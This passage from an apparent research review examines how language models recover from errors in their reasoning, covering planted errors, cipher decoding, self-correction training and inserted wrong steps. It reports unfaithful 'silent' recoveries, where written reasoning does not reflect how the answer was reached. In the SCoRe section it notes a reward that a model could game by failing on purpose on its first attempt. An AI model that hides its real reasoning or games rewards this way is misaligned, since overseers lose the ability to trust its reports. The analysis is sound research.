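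Faithful recoveries were more common when the text contained more evidence of the error. GPT-4 recovered faithfully from 58–73% of copying errors, 51–68% of calculation errors and 13–25% of propagated errors. Unfaithful recoveries did not follow this pattern, and on ASDiv and SVAMP they were most common after propagated errors.

A likely reason is that a visible repair requires the model to find a conflict in the text and then find or recalculate the right number. A repeated error makes the conflict harder to see. In a silent recovery, the model may work out the answer from the question while the written steps continue with the wrong value, so changes to those steps should affect the answer less. Yee and colleagues similarly conclude that there are two mechanisms, one that the written reasoning reflects and one that it largely leaves out.

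The evidence for two mechanisms is suggestive but not conclusive. For GPT-4, adding 101 instead of 1 made faithful recoveries more common and unfaithful ones less common. But both rates are shares of the same responses, and together they made up at least 94% of them after the larger error, so the rise in faithful recoveries left little room for unfaithful ones. GPT-4 may simply have commented on errors that it would otherwise have fixed silently.

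The results also differed by model. For Llama 3, the larger error raised the rates of both faithful and unfaithful recovery, which doesn't fit the paper's summary that whatever increased one decreased the other. When the text contained typing errors, Claude 3 Opus recovered almost every time, but at most 1.4% of its responses were faithful recoveries.

### Errors that models make themselves

Planted errors may differ from a model's own. Yee and colleagues examined 74 faulty solutions that GPT-4 had written with no errors planted, and only seven involved a calculation error that then propagated. Later researchers have classified many more natural errors, including those of reasoning models.

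*Reasoning Jury* (2026) based its categories on the faults found in three models' reasoning. They include misuse of a given or previously computed value, numerical calculation errors, and incorrect claims about mathematical facts. These roughly match the three groups above, except that a model can sometimes check a mathematical claim by proving it. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) more simply divides errors into incorrect calculations and incorrect premises, which are added facts or assumptions that contradict the problem or an earlier step.

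Researchers in this area use the word "hallucination" broadly. *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (2026), a study of models that design software diagrams, compares parts of its classification to self-contradiction and repeated changes of mind. It also cites a 2025 survey by Lee and Hockenmaier that evaluates reasoning by groundedness, validity, coherence and utility. The first two criteria come close to the distinction here, since a hallucinated step lacks grounds and a computational mistake is an invalid step from good grounds.

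Even the simpler labels are hard to apply. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) used o4-mini to look for copying errors and arithmetic errors in the reasoning of models that the researchers had trained on probability questions. The first author checked 30 labels for each kind of error and agreed with 25 for copying and 23 for arithmetic.

The mix of errors also depends on the task. In *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), experts examined wrong answers to engineering problems and traced most of them to calculation slips. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) examined cases where models reasoning about images replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Calculation errors were never the most common cause and often made up less than 10% of cases.

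We can learn little about recovery from such counts when researchers look only at failures, because the counts leave out errors that the model repaired. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) marks the statement at which a model's reasoning about a computer program first goes wrong, but only when the final output was also wrong. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* also samples only wrong answers.

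Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, studied hallucinated steps that contradict the prompt. They gave reasoning models a list of connections between eight numbered points and asked whether four colors could color the points so that no two connected points matched. The models sometimes stated connections that weren't on the list. An extra connection can make a solvable puzzle impossible, and "impossible" was the most common wrong answer.

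DeepSeek-R1 wrongly called a puzzle impossible 39 times in the version with numbered points. In 33 of those cases, it had invented connections that would have made its answer right. For Grok 3 Mini Beta on its low setting, the figure was only 17 of 143, so that model also made other kinds of mistakes. The most commonly invented connection was between points 6 and 7, the two highest numbers. The researchers then built puzzles that were solvable without that connection and impossible with it, and error rates rose for almost all the models. This is good evidence that the invented connections caused wrong answers.

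Heyman and Zylberberg also saw models notice and correct invented connections in "a considerable number of responses", though they didn't count those responses. Every prompt contained the full list of connections, so, as with the cipher, having the correct information available didn't guarantee that a model would correct the invented ones.

### Whether the distinction is only a description

A skeptic could object that a model produces every token by the same procedure, whether it is copying a number, adding two numbers or naming a birthday. On this view, the model does nothing different when it hallucinates, and the labels "hallucination" and "computational mistake" only describe how a reader compares the text with the prompt or the world. Kalai and colleagues' theory partly supports this objection. It treats all errors as one set, applies to reasoning models too, and doesn't depend on next-token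 prediction. Their paper also presents its DEEPSEEK example under two headings, once as a hallucination and once as the result of a poor model.

The kind of error predicts whether the model recovers. GPT-4 produced every continuation in the same way, but it recovered from 95–99% of copying errors, 74–79% of calculation errors and 26–54% of propagated errors. The rates would not differ like this if the distinction existed only in the reader's description.

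This reply supports sorting errors by the evidence available to correct them better than it supports using the word "hallucination". The researchers typed in all of those errors, so the errors differed only in their position and the surrounding text. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model's own inventions and miscalculations arise in different ways. A model could also repair some inventions more easily than some wrong sums. The third x and the wrong birthday are both hallucinations under most definitions, but o1-preview could check the x against the ciphertext, while DeepSeek-V3's prompt contained nothing that could correct the date.

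## Shift ciphers: when a likely word overrides the decoded letters

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW, and moving each letter back three places recovers CAT. A model that decodes a letter wrongly can always redo it, because the ciphertext and the rule are both in the prompt. But the answer is usually a word, and a language model gives some words a much higher probability than others, so the word it finally writes can differ from the letters it has just decoded.

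### Common words and nonsense strings

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested GPT models on shift ciphers, mostly without written steps, and found that accuracy depended on how probable the answer was and how common the shift. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, examined what happens when the model writes out its steps.

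The researchers sorted seven-letter strings into five groups by their probability under GPT-2, an older model, from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". They encoded 100 strings from each group at all 25 possible shifts and gave them to GPT-4 one at a time. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar trends.

GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on the form of the prompt. When it had to answer directly, it got nothing right at most shifts. When the prompt asked for one decoded letter per line, its accuracy averaged 32%. It did better when it also converted each letter to a number and subtracted the shift. When both the input and the output were numbers instead of letters, it was almost always right. So GPT-4 could do the arithmetic, and its trouble came from working with letters and words.

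A system that simply applies the rule should decode probable and improbable answers equally well. But at a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded 70% of the most common words and only 26% of the least probable strings. At a shift of 4, it correctly decoded 53% and 8%, respectively.

### How the letters went wrong

Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, then recovered towards 25. That pattern makes sense if GPT-4 can count in either direction, since moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one. Decoding a shift of n then requires counting only min(n, 26 − n) places, with some chance of error at each. This counting doesn't appear in the chain of thought, which has only one line per letter.

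The choice between two directions also caused errors. At shifts of 20 to 23, GPT-4 often moved the right number of places in the wrong direction. At a shift of 23, for example, W should decode to Z, three places forward, but moving three places back gives T.

A shift of 13 moves each letter as far as possible in either direction, so it should be the hardest, but accuracy peaked there. People on internet forums use this shift, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers and puzzle answers, so it is by far the most common in online text. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 had partly memorised it. Shifts of 1 and 3 are also common, but they are easy, so good scores on them could come from either memory or calculation.

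### When the word and the letters disagree

The researchers also compared GPT-4's final word with the letters it had written just before. Each row of the table gives the results for 100 strings.

| Type of answer | Shift | Letters right, word right | Letters right, word wrong | Letters wrong, word right | Letters wrong, word wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word | 4 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
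| Common word | 13 | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Nonsense | 4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Nonsense | 13 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

For common words at a shift of 13, 55 of the 70 right answers were silent recoveries from at least one wrongly decoded letter.

At a shift of 4, GPT-4 gave the right final word after 46% of its faulty chains when the answer was a common word, but after only 1% when it was nonsense. It also gave wrong final answers after decoding every letter correctly, in 7 of 26 cases for common words and 14 of 21 for nonsense. There were few correct chains, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the difference is large.

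It is less clear whether these changes help overall. The paper reports that final words were generally less accurate than the letters before them, especially for improbable answers. But in three of the four rows above, the final words were more accurate. The exception is nonsense at a shift of 4, where 21 chains had the right letters but only 8 final answers were right.

A preference for likely words can't explain every repair. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 also recovered from 19 of 84 faulty chains when the answer was a nonsense string such as "xcbrouw". The researchers suggest that GPT-4 had memorised enough of this cipher to go straight from the ciphertext to the answer, so it could still answer correctly when the letters written in the chain were wrong.

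### The same letters, two different answers

A model's preference for likely words can either repair or damage its answer. As a made-up example of a repair, suppose a model decodes FDW with a shift of 3 and gets C and A right, but decodes the last letter as V instead of T. Its steps spell CAV, but it writes the correct answer, CAT, because CAT is a far more likely word.

Now suppose the ciphertext is FDY. The model decodes every letter correctly and again gets CAV. If it again writes CAT, it has replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The decoded letters are the same in both cases, so the model can't tell from them which case it is in.

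We can put numbers on this, though the ones here are arbitrary. Say the model decodes each letter correctly 90% of the time, its errors fall evenly on the other 25 letters, and CAT is 1,000 times as common as CAV. If the letters spell CAV, the odds that the message was really CAT are

1,000 × (0.1/25) / 0.9 ≈ 4.4 to 1.

CAT is then the better guess and would be right about 82% of the time. If the model decoded 99% of letters correctly, the odds of CAT would drop to about 0.4 to 1, and the model should keep CAV. So favouring a likely word is reasonable when the steps are unreliable and the message is ordinary English, but it fails when the message contains an unusual string.

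The model can check the ciphertext instead of guessing. Moving back three places turns W into T and Y into V. It could also encode its answer and compare the result with the prompt. CAT encodes to FDW, which doesn't match FDY.

### Whether the written letters matter

To test whether GPT-4 used the decoded letters it so often overrode, the researchers told it to go through the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each letter. Accuracy fell to about the level of the prompt with no steps. Asking GPT-4 to think of each letter without writing it down didn't help either.

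Without the letters, GPT-4 tended to produce likely words related to the prompt, such as "encryption", "decoded" and "Instagram". So the written letters guide the answer, even when some are wrong. Six correct letters out of seven can still be enough to identify the right word.

The letters in the worked example at the start of the prompt mattered much less. When the researchers replaced them with random ones, so that the word "stay" followed the letters w, a, b and i, GPT-4 did about as well. They concluded that the example mainly shows the format to follow.

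### The effect in later models

After *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues also analysed o1. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) cites both studies for the observation that a model's performance depends on how probable the task and the text are. Musawi and Lu built their own test around this observation, using 25 texts of English words and 25 of random letters.

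GPT-4o, which they tested in December 2024, wrote out each letter when it decoded. The table shows how many whole texts it got right.

| Text | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Random letters | 28% | 40% | 32% |

Musawi and Lu attribute the gap to memory, suggesting that GPT-4o had learned how particular words look in code. That is plausible for a shift of 3, the classic Caesar cipher, but less so for shifts of 6 and 9, which are rarer online. A preference for likely words would produce the same gap, and their data don't distinguish between the two explanations.

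In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) set a harder task. They encrypted 262 invented records, such as passport details and police reports, with nine ciphers. Each model had to work out the rule from three solved examples.

Some models filled in parts of the text with plausible guesses. One model decoded a record about a sergeant in a homicide department as a record about a manager in finance. To measure how much models relied on such guesses, Li and colleagues took the 40 most predictable records and introduced irregularities, such as changing "Card Number" to "Card Numbr". Average accuracy fell from 59% to 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary chat model, and from 39% to 10% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Some of the changes also made the records longer, which may account for part of the drop.

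In another comparison, by contrast, all seven models did better on familiar texts, such as quotations from Shakespeare, than on private records, by 12 to 20 percentage points. They may have memorized some of the quotations.

Li and colleagues' error counts give only weak support for their description of guessing from meaning as a habit of chat models. They sorted the errors of three chat models and three reasoning models, and such guesses made up no more than 16% of errors for any model on any cipher. On rot-13, the share was 16% for the chat model DeepSeek-V3 and 13% for the reasoning model o1-mini.

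Wrong names were much more common, accounting for more than half of the chat models' errors on rot-13. In one case, a model turned Jane Doe into John Doe. Context does little to prevent these errors, because the wrong name fits the record as well as the right one.

### Doubting a correct answer

A reasoning model can check its work before it answers, but an unlikely result can make it doubt letters it decoded correctly. Musawi and Lu saw this when they gave random letters to QwQ-32B, a small reasoning model. It often questioned its answer because the decoded text wasn't English, and it ran out of tokens before finishing. It got none of the random texts right, while Qwen2.5-32B, a non-reasoning model of the same size, got 8% right at a shift of 3.

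DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included the same objection to a text of random letters, but the model did not change its answer, which was correct. Musawi and Lu tried only one such text because R1's servers were unstable at the time.

They also asked R1 five times to encode "rakibo zlmqwe" with a shift of 3. The right answer is "udnler coptzh", and all five attempts were wrong. Four swapped two neighbouring letters, as in "udnelr", and one had a single wrong letter. Musawi and Lu note that R1 could write correct steps and still give a wrong final answer. A likely word can't have caused these errors, since none of the answers is a word. They look more like copying errors, so a mismatch between the steps and the answer doesn't always mean that the model substituted a familiar word.

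Li and colleagues report that reasoning models overthink easy ciphers and fall into "unnecessary self-correction loops". They don't count these loops, but some of their scores are consistent with this. On a cipher that only reverses the text, o1 got 15% right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 64%. o1 also did worse on rot-13 than on Atbash (which swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on), even though Li and colleagues rate Atbash as harder.

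Low scores alone can't show that self-correction caused the errors, and OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought. DeepSeek-R1's errors on the backwards cipher suggest another problem. In 45% of them, R1 recovered the meaning of the record but rearranged the sentence, for instance by turning it into a list of labelled fields. R1 failed to decode the text at all in only 6% of them.

The newest models in these studies date from around the start of 2025, so their scores don't measure how well 2026 models decode ciphers.

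### Which steps fail

Most of these results are for whole words or texts, but *KOR-Bench* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2024) looked at the separate operations that ciphers require. Its cipher questions cover 25 rules, and the prompt explains each rule in full. o1-preview answered 83% of these questions correctly, compared with 43% for GPT-4o.

They then took five rules that caused many errors and guided 16 models, including GPT-4o but not o1-preview, through each rule one operation at a time. The models rarely made mistakes when encoding characters or dividing text into groups, but they made more when shifting or substituting letters, and they also often miscalculated. They failed almost every time a rule required them to rotate an arrangement of letters, or to fill in or read out a grid under certain conditions.

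Whether a likely word can repair an error probably depends on the kind of error. A mistake in shifting one letter leaves the others readable, as in CAV, but a wrong rotation can change every letter and may leave no recognisable word to suggest the answer.

Ma and colleagues also prompted the 16 models to check their answers for errors and try again, for up to five rounds. Accuracy across the whole benchmark, which includes logic, puzzles and other tasks, rose by an average of 10.36%, mostly in the first two rounds.

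### A message that makes sense

In OpenAI's demonstration, o1-preview's faulty list of pairs would have decoded to STRAWBERRX, an obvious misspelling. If the message had ended in ten random letters, an X in place of a Y would not have stood out, and the model would have needed to check the ciphertext or the letter count to find the error.

The familiar word also makes the demonstration a weaker test of decoding, because a model that decoded only the first few letters could have guessed the rest. A stricter test would end the message with a deliberate misspelling, such as STRAWBERRX, so that the more plausible answer, "strawberry", would be wrong.

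Li and colleagues included a cipher based on the demonstration. It replaces each letter with its two neighbours in the alphabet, so P becomes OQ. This is simpler than OpenAI's version, where the two letters can be further apart. The full o1 model decoded 50% of the records and DeepSeek-R1 decoded 24%, while no other model reached 5%. R1's score rose to 73% when Li and colleagues stated the rule in the prompt, which means that much of its difficulty was in finding the rule.

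## Finding a mistake and fixing it: from GPT-4 to reasoning models

About a year before OpenAI published the cipher transcript, the best evidence suggested that language models could not find and fix their own mistakes the way o1-preview does in it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review their own answers and found that the reviews usually made the results worse. The scores are now out of date, but Huang, Chen and colleagues also identified a flaw in earlier tests of self-correction that is still easy to repeat.

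### Asking a model to check its answer

Huang and colleagues had the model answer a question, review its answer for problems, and then answer again using the review. They allowed up to two rounds of review and re-answering on three question sets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). GPT-3.5 answered the full sets. GPT-4 answered 200 questions each from GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, and 100 from HotpotQA.

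Papers on two earlier methods, RCI and Reflexion, had reported large gains from loops like this one. But those experiments stopped the loop as soon as an answer matched the correct one. Huang and colleagues ran the loop both with and without this use of the correct answer.

| Model | Questions | First answer | After two rounds, no outside help | Loop stops at the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
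| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

With the stopping rule, accuracy can't fall, because the model never revises a right answer. The model can also infer from each new round that its last answer was wrong. CommonSenseQA offers five options per question, so a model that started at 75.8% and then guessed at random among the options it hadn't tried would reach 87.9% after two rounds. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%, only 1.8 percentage points higher.

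Without the rule, the model has to decide whether to keep its answer. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to 74.7% of the GSM8K questions. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

The models did repair some errors. In one problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come. She invites 16 people and pays $2 per bag. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, so it counted them twice and answered $18. When it reviewed its answer, it found the double counting and corrected the total to $24.

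The evidence that reviews do harm is weaker for the stronger models. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer and explain, its GSM8K score went from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question in 200. The wording of the prompt also matters, since some prompts told the model to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. The results for GPT-4-Turbo seem to show only that the reviews didn't help.

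The cipher example also differs from Huang and colleagues' tests, in which models were prompted to doubt answers they had already finished. o1-preview counted the letters again in the middle of its reasoning, without being asked.

### Separating the search from the repair

When a model's review fails, the model may have missed the mistake, or it may have found it but been unable to fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding and fixing separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*.

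BIG-Bench Mistake is a collection of 2,186 chains of thought that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five tasks. The tasks are sorting words, tracking objects as people swap them, deducing an order from clues, multistep arithmetic, and Dyck languages, in which the model must close a string of open brackets in the right order. At least three people read each chain in the first four tasks and marked the first wrong step, with almost perfect agreement. A program did most of the marking for the bracket task.

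In one of the chains, PaLM 2 sorts "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". Its fourth step leaves out "hypochlorite", but its final answer has all four words in the right order. This is a silent recovery, and the collection contains many chains that reach the right answer despite a marked mistake. In the deduction task, 294 of the 300 chains contain a mistake, and 45 reach the right answer. Only six chains have no mistake, so at least 39 of the right answers came from faulty chains.

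Tyen and colleagues tested whether models could find mistakes by giving them a chain of reasoning and asking for the number of the first wrong step, or for confirmation that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with an accuracy of 39.8% when it read the whole chain and replied with only a number, and 52.9% when it judged one step at a time. Its accuracy fell to 43.4% when it reasoned about each step before judging it. Tyen and colleagues suggest that every extra judgement is another chance to mark a correct step as wrong. If a checker wrongly rejected 5% of correct steps, it would pass a flawless eight-step chain only 66% of the time.

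To test the repair, the researchers told PaLM 2 where its first mistake was. They deleted that step and everything after it, had the model rewrite the step until it differed from the original (up to eight tries), and let it finish the chain. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Restarting from a randomly chosen step corrected only 5% to 22%.

Knowing the mistake's location helped, but most wrong answers stayed wrong on every task, so "can correct them" is a generous summary. The procedure also deletes the error from the text, which a model can't do in its own chain of thought.

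### GPT-4 and o3 on the same benchmark

Reasoning models are much better at finding mistakes. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested several of them, including OpenAI's o3, on BIG-Bench Mistake. For GPT-4, they list its scores when it replied with only a step number. The table also includes GPT-4's best score from any of Tyen and colleagues' three methods.

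| Task | GPT-4, step number only | GPT-4, best method | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck languages | 17.1% | 44.3% | 88.7% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 67.7% | 82.7% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0% | 44.0% | 91.0% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3% | 90.7% | 92.0% |
| Word sorting | 35.0% | 44.3% | 64.3% |

The middle column favors GPT-4 because it reports the best method for each task, chosen after the results were known. Its figure for Dyck languages also comes from a smaller sample. GPT-4 was given three worked examples, while the reasoning models were given none. Even so, o3 is far ahead on arithmetic and Dyck languages. On tracking objects, nearly all of o3's lead disappears when GPT-4 can reason about each step.

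Qwen3-30B-A3B allows a cleaner comparison because it comes in a "thinking" version, which is a reasoning model, and an "instruct" version, which is not. The thinking version scored 50.8% on word sorting and 38.1% on Dyck languages, while the instruct version scored 2.8% and 15.2%. Their scores on arithmetic and object tracking were within a percentage point of each other. Training for reasoning seems to help a great deal with finding mistakes in some tasks and hardly at all in others. One reasoning model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, scored below GPT-4's step-number results on deduction and word sorting.

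These scores measure how well a model finds a mistake when the prompt tells it to look for one, in chains that PaLM 2 wrote and that mostly contain one. To recover in its own chain of thought, a model has to start looking without being prompted, find the error in text it has just produced, and replace it. A high score makes that more plausible, since a model can't explicitly correct an error it can't recognise, but it doesn't show that the model checks its own work or that its corrections are right. von Recum and colleagues tested recovery separately, by inserting disruptions into models' own chains.

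### Practising on two attempts

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that training Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to imitate examples of corrections didn't work well as a way to teach it to correct itself. The model answered each problem in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and was then told that there might be an error and that it should correct any it found. The instruction was the same whether the first answer was right or wrong.

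One form of imitation, STaR, used only the model's own successful corrections. The other, Pair-SFT, paired wrong answers with right ones to the same problem. The researchers also tried adding pairs in which both answers were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone. Their own method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
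|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right–right pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right–right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Kumar and colleagues give two reasons why imitation fails. First, the examples contain mistakes from an earlier version of the model, and training changes the mistakes it makes. During Pair-SFT, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its new ones. Second, the model can learn to write the best first answer it can and then repeat it, which scores well on the training problems and explains the row of zeros in the table.

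Ordinary reinforcement learning removes the mismatch because the model practises on its own current mistakes. In their tests, though, the model still learned to repeat its first answer. SCoRe therefore has two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward only for a correct second attempt, and a penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. It can't raise its score by answering better the first time, so it has to learn to change its answers.

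In the second stage, both attempts earn a reward, and the second also earns a bonus for improvement. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the bonus is

α(r₂ − r₁),

where α is a positive number that Kumar and colleagues say should ideally be above 1. With α = 2, the rewards for both attempts add up as follows.

| First attempt | Second attempt | Total without bonus | Total with bonus |
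|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −1 |

Changing a right answer to a wrong one is now penalized more than failing twice. But the total is highest when the model fails first and then succeeds, so in principle a model could raise its total by failing on purpose the first time. That doesn't seem to have happened on MATH, where first-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

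One of the trained model's corrections involves the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. On its first attempt, the model multiplied the numbers to get 192 and gave the remainder as 1. On its second, it replaced the 8 with 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7, and got 24, which leaves the correct remainder of 3. The mistake was computational, and all its inputs were still in the text.

The paper's main result is a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction on MATH, from the original model's loss of 11.2 points on the second attempt to the trained model's gain of 4.4. As the last two columns of the table show, 14.4 of those points came from fewer spoiled answers and 1.2 from additional repairs, so SCoRe mostly taught the model to leave right answers alone. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems used to test Gemini 1.0 Pro, most of the improvement came from repairs, which rose from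 7.9% of problems to 15.2%, while spoiled answers fell from 4.9% to 3.0%.

### Rewarding only the final answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes training a preliminary version, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which has only learned to continue text. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct final answers and for following a set format, but not for corrections. The final R1 model first learned from a small set of long worked examples and then went through more reinforcement learning.

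The training method, GRPO, compares a model's attempts at the same problem. *ScRPO* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes each attempt's score as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the spread of rewards in the group. If two of eight attempts are right, and the reward is 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25. Before scaling, each right attempt then gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training makes the text of the right attempts more likely and that of the wrong attempts less likely.

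Rewarding correct final answers can teach a model to correct mistakes without any examples of correction. An attempt at the pencil problem that runs "3 × 12 = 38… wait, 36… 41" earns the full reward, while one that keeps the 38 earns nothing. Because the method rewards the whole attempt, it strengthens the original slip along with the repair, but attempts that contain only the slip count against making it. The method also doesn't distinguish an explicit recovery from a silent one, because both end in the right answer.

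Kumar and colleagues found that when a model trained on single attempts had to try again, its accuracy fell from 61.8% to 59.4%. This doesn't contradict DeepSeek's approach, because R1 can correct itself in its chain of thought, within a single attempt, and be rewarded for it.

DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" during R1-Zero's training, in which the model stopped partway through an equation, wrote "wait", and began to re-evaluate its steps. The company said the model had developed this behavior through reinforcement learning without being taught it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) disputed that account in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, reporting that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero started from, already wrote passages of this kind.

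The two findings are compatible if reinforcement learning changed how often the behavior occurs. GRPO can only reward attempts that the model produces, so it could not have strengthened this behavior in a base model that never reconsidered a step. Reinforcement learning could have made an existing but occasional behavior frequent, and perhaps more accurate.

Li, Lu and colleagues also tested whether small reasoning models trained on R1's output benefit from a prompt to check their work. Average accuracy on five sets of math problems rose from 58.8% to 59.2% for the smaller model and stayed at 74.6% for the larger one. So Huang and colleagues' result partly holds for these models, in that a simple request to check still adds little.

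In ScRPO, their own training method, the model is told that an earlier answer was wrong, then writes an analysis and a new solution. If the new solution is right, the training reinforces only the words of the analysis. ScRPO brought the averages to 64.8% and 77.8%, compared with 62.5% and 76.4% for GRPO alone. The model needs the answer key only during training.

### The same error in the user's text and the model's own

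If base models already have some ability to correct errors, why do ordinary chat models so rarely use it? *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same error in two positions. In one version, the user's message asks for 1 + 1 and adds "The answer is 3." In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model has to continue its own reply, which already begins with the false answer. A model that corrects the error in the user's message must know enough to correct it in its own reply.

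The benchmark has 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 word problems with planted reasoning errors, and 448 math problems with errors that came from language models. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's text) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's text).

It averaged 64.5% across 14 open non-reasoning models. At that level, a model that recovers from 80% of the errors in a user's message would recover from only about 28% of the same errors in its own output.

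The two versions differ in where the error appears as well as who made it, so the result doesn't establish that the models trust their own work too much. After a user's message, the model has to start a reply, and commenting on the false answer is a natural way to start. After "The answer is 3." in its own reply, the natural continuation is to stop, as the model in Tsui's illustration did. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate authorship from position in the conversation.

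The size of the gap also depends on the errors being planted. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the models as a user's text, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They could have caught that small share the first time. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge, or because they had it and didn't use it.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples. In five common collections for ordinary chat models, the typical example contains no words such as "wait", "but" or "however", while in two large collections written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning-model collections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%.

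The apparent conflict with Kumar and colleagues' finding that imitation fails may come from differences between the experiments. Their model imitated corrections it had made between one complete answer and the next, and they tested it on its own new mistakes. Tsui's model imitated corrections that a reasoning model had made in the middle of a chain, and was tested on planted errors. Imitation may therefore work when the examples come from a model that already corrects itself, but Tsui's test doesn't show how well the trained model would correct its own errors.

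Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. The next table shows average accuracy when the error was in the model's own text.

| Model without reasoning | No prompt | With "Wait" | Corresponding reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% (DeepSeek-R1-0528) |
| phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% (phi-4-reasoning-plus) |
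| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% (thinking mode) |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% (thinking mode) |

This is strong evidence that the ordinary models had the knowledge to fix these errors but that something kept them from using it. It also supports the view that reasoning training partly brings out an existing ability.

But Tsui inserted "Wait" directly after a known error, while a model working alone has to decide when to write it. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the scores don't measure how often the same word would lead a model to change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues' tests included answers that were right at first, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell by almost half after self-correction.

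## Wrong steps inserted into a model's reasoning

BIG-Bench Mistake prompts models to look for an error. To test whether models recover unprompted, researchers can interrupt a chain of thought, insert something wrong, and let the model continue. Two experiments of this kind led to nearly opposite conclusions. Von Recum and colleagues found that reasoning models almost always recovered, while *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy sometimes collapsed.

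### One changed step in a solved problem

von Recum and colleagues tested nine reasoning models with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. All nine are open-weight models, which means that anyone can download them, read their full chains of thought and edit the text. The main test used 600 competition mathematics problems that every model had already solved, so that a wrong answer after the edit would be more likely to come from the edit.

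Each model started from its own successful chain. The researchers cut the chain off at about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length and made one of seven changes at that point. The same model then continued the text eight times, which gave 168,000 continuations per model. The same test on 231 science problems and 326 logic problems gave broadly similar results.

Their main measure is *majority robustness*, the share of altered chains for which at least five of the eight continuations reach the right answer. This measure can hide a fair number of failures. If each continuation independently has probability p of being right, the chance of passing is

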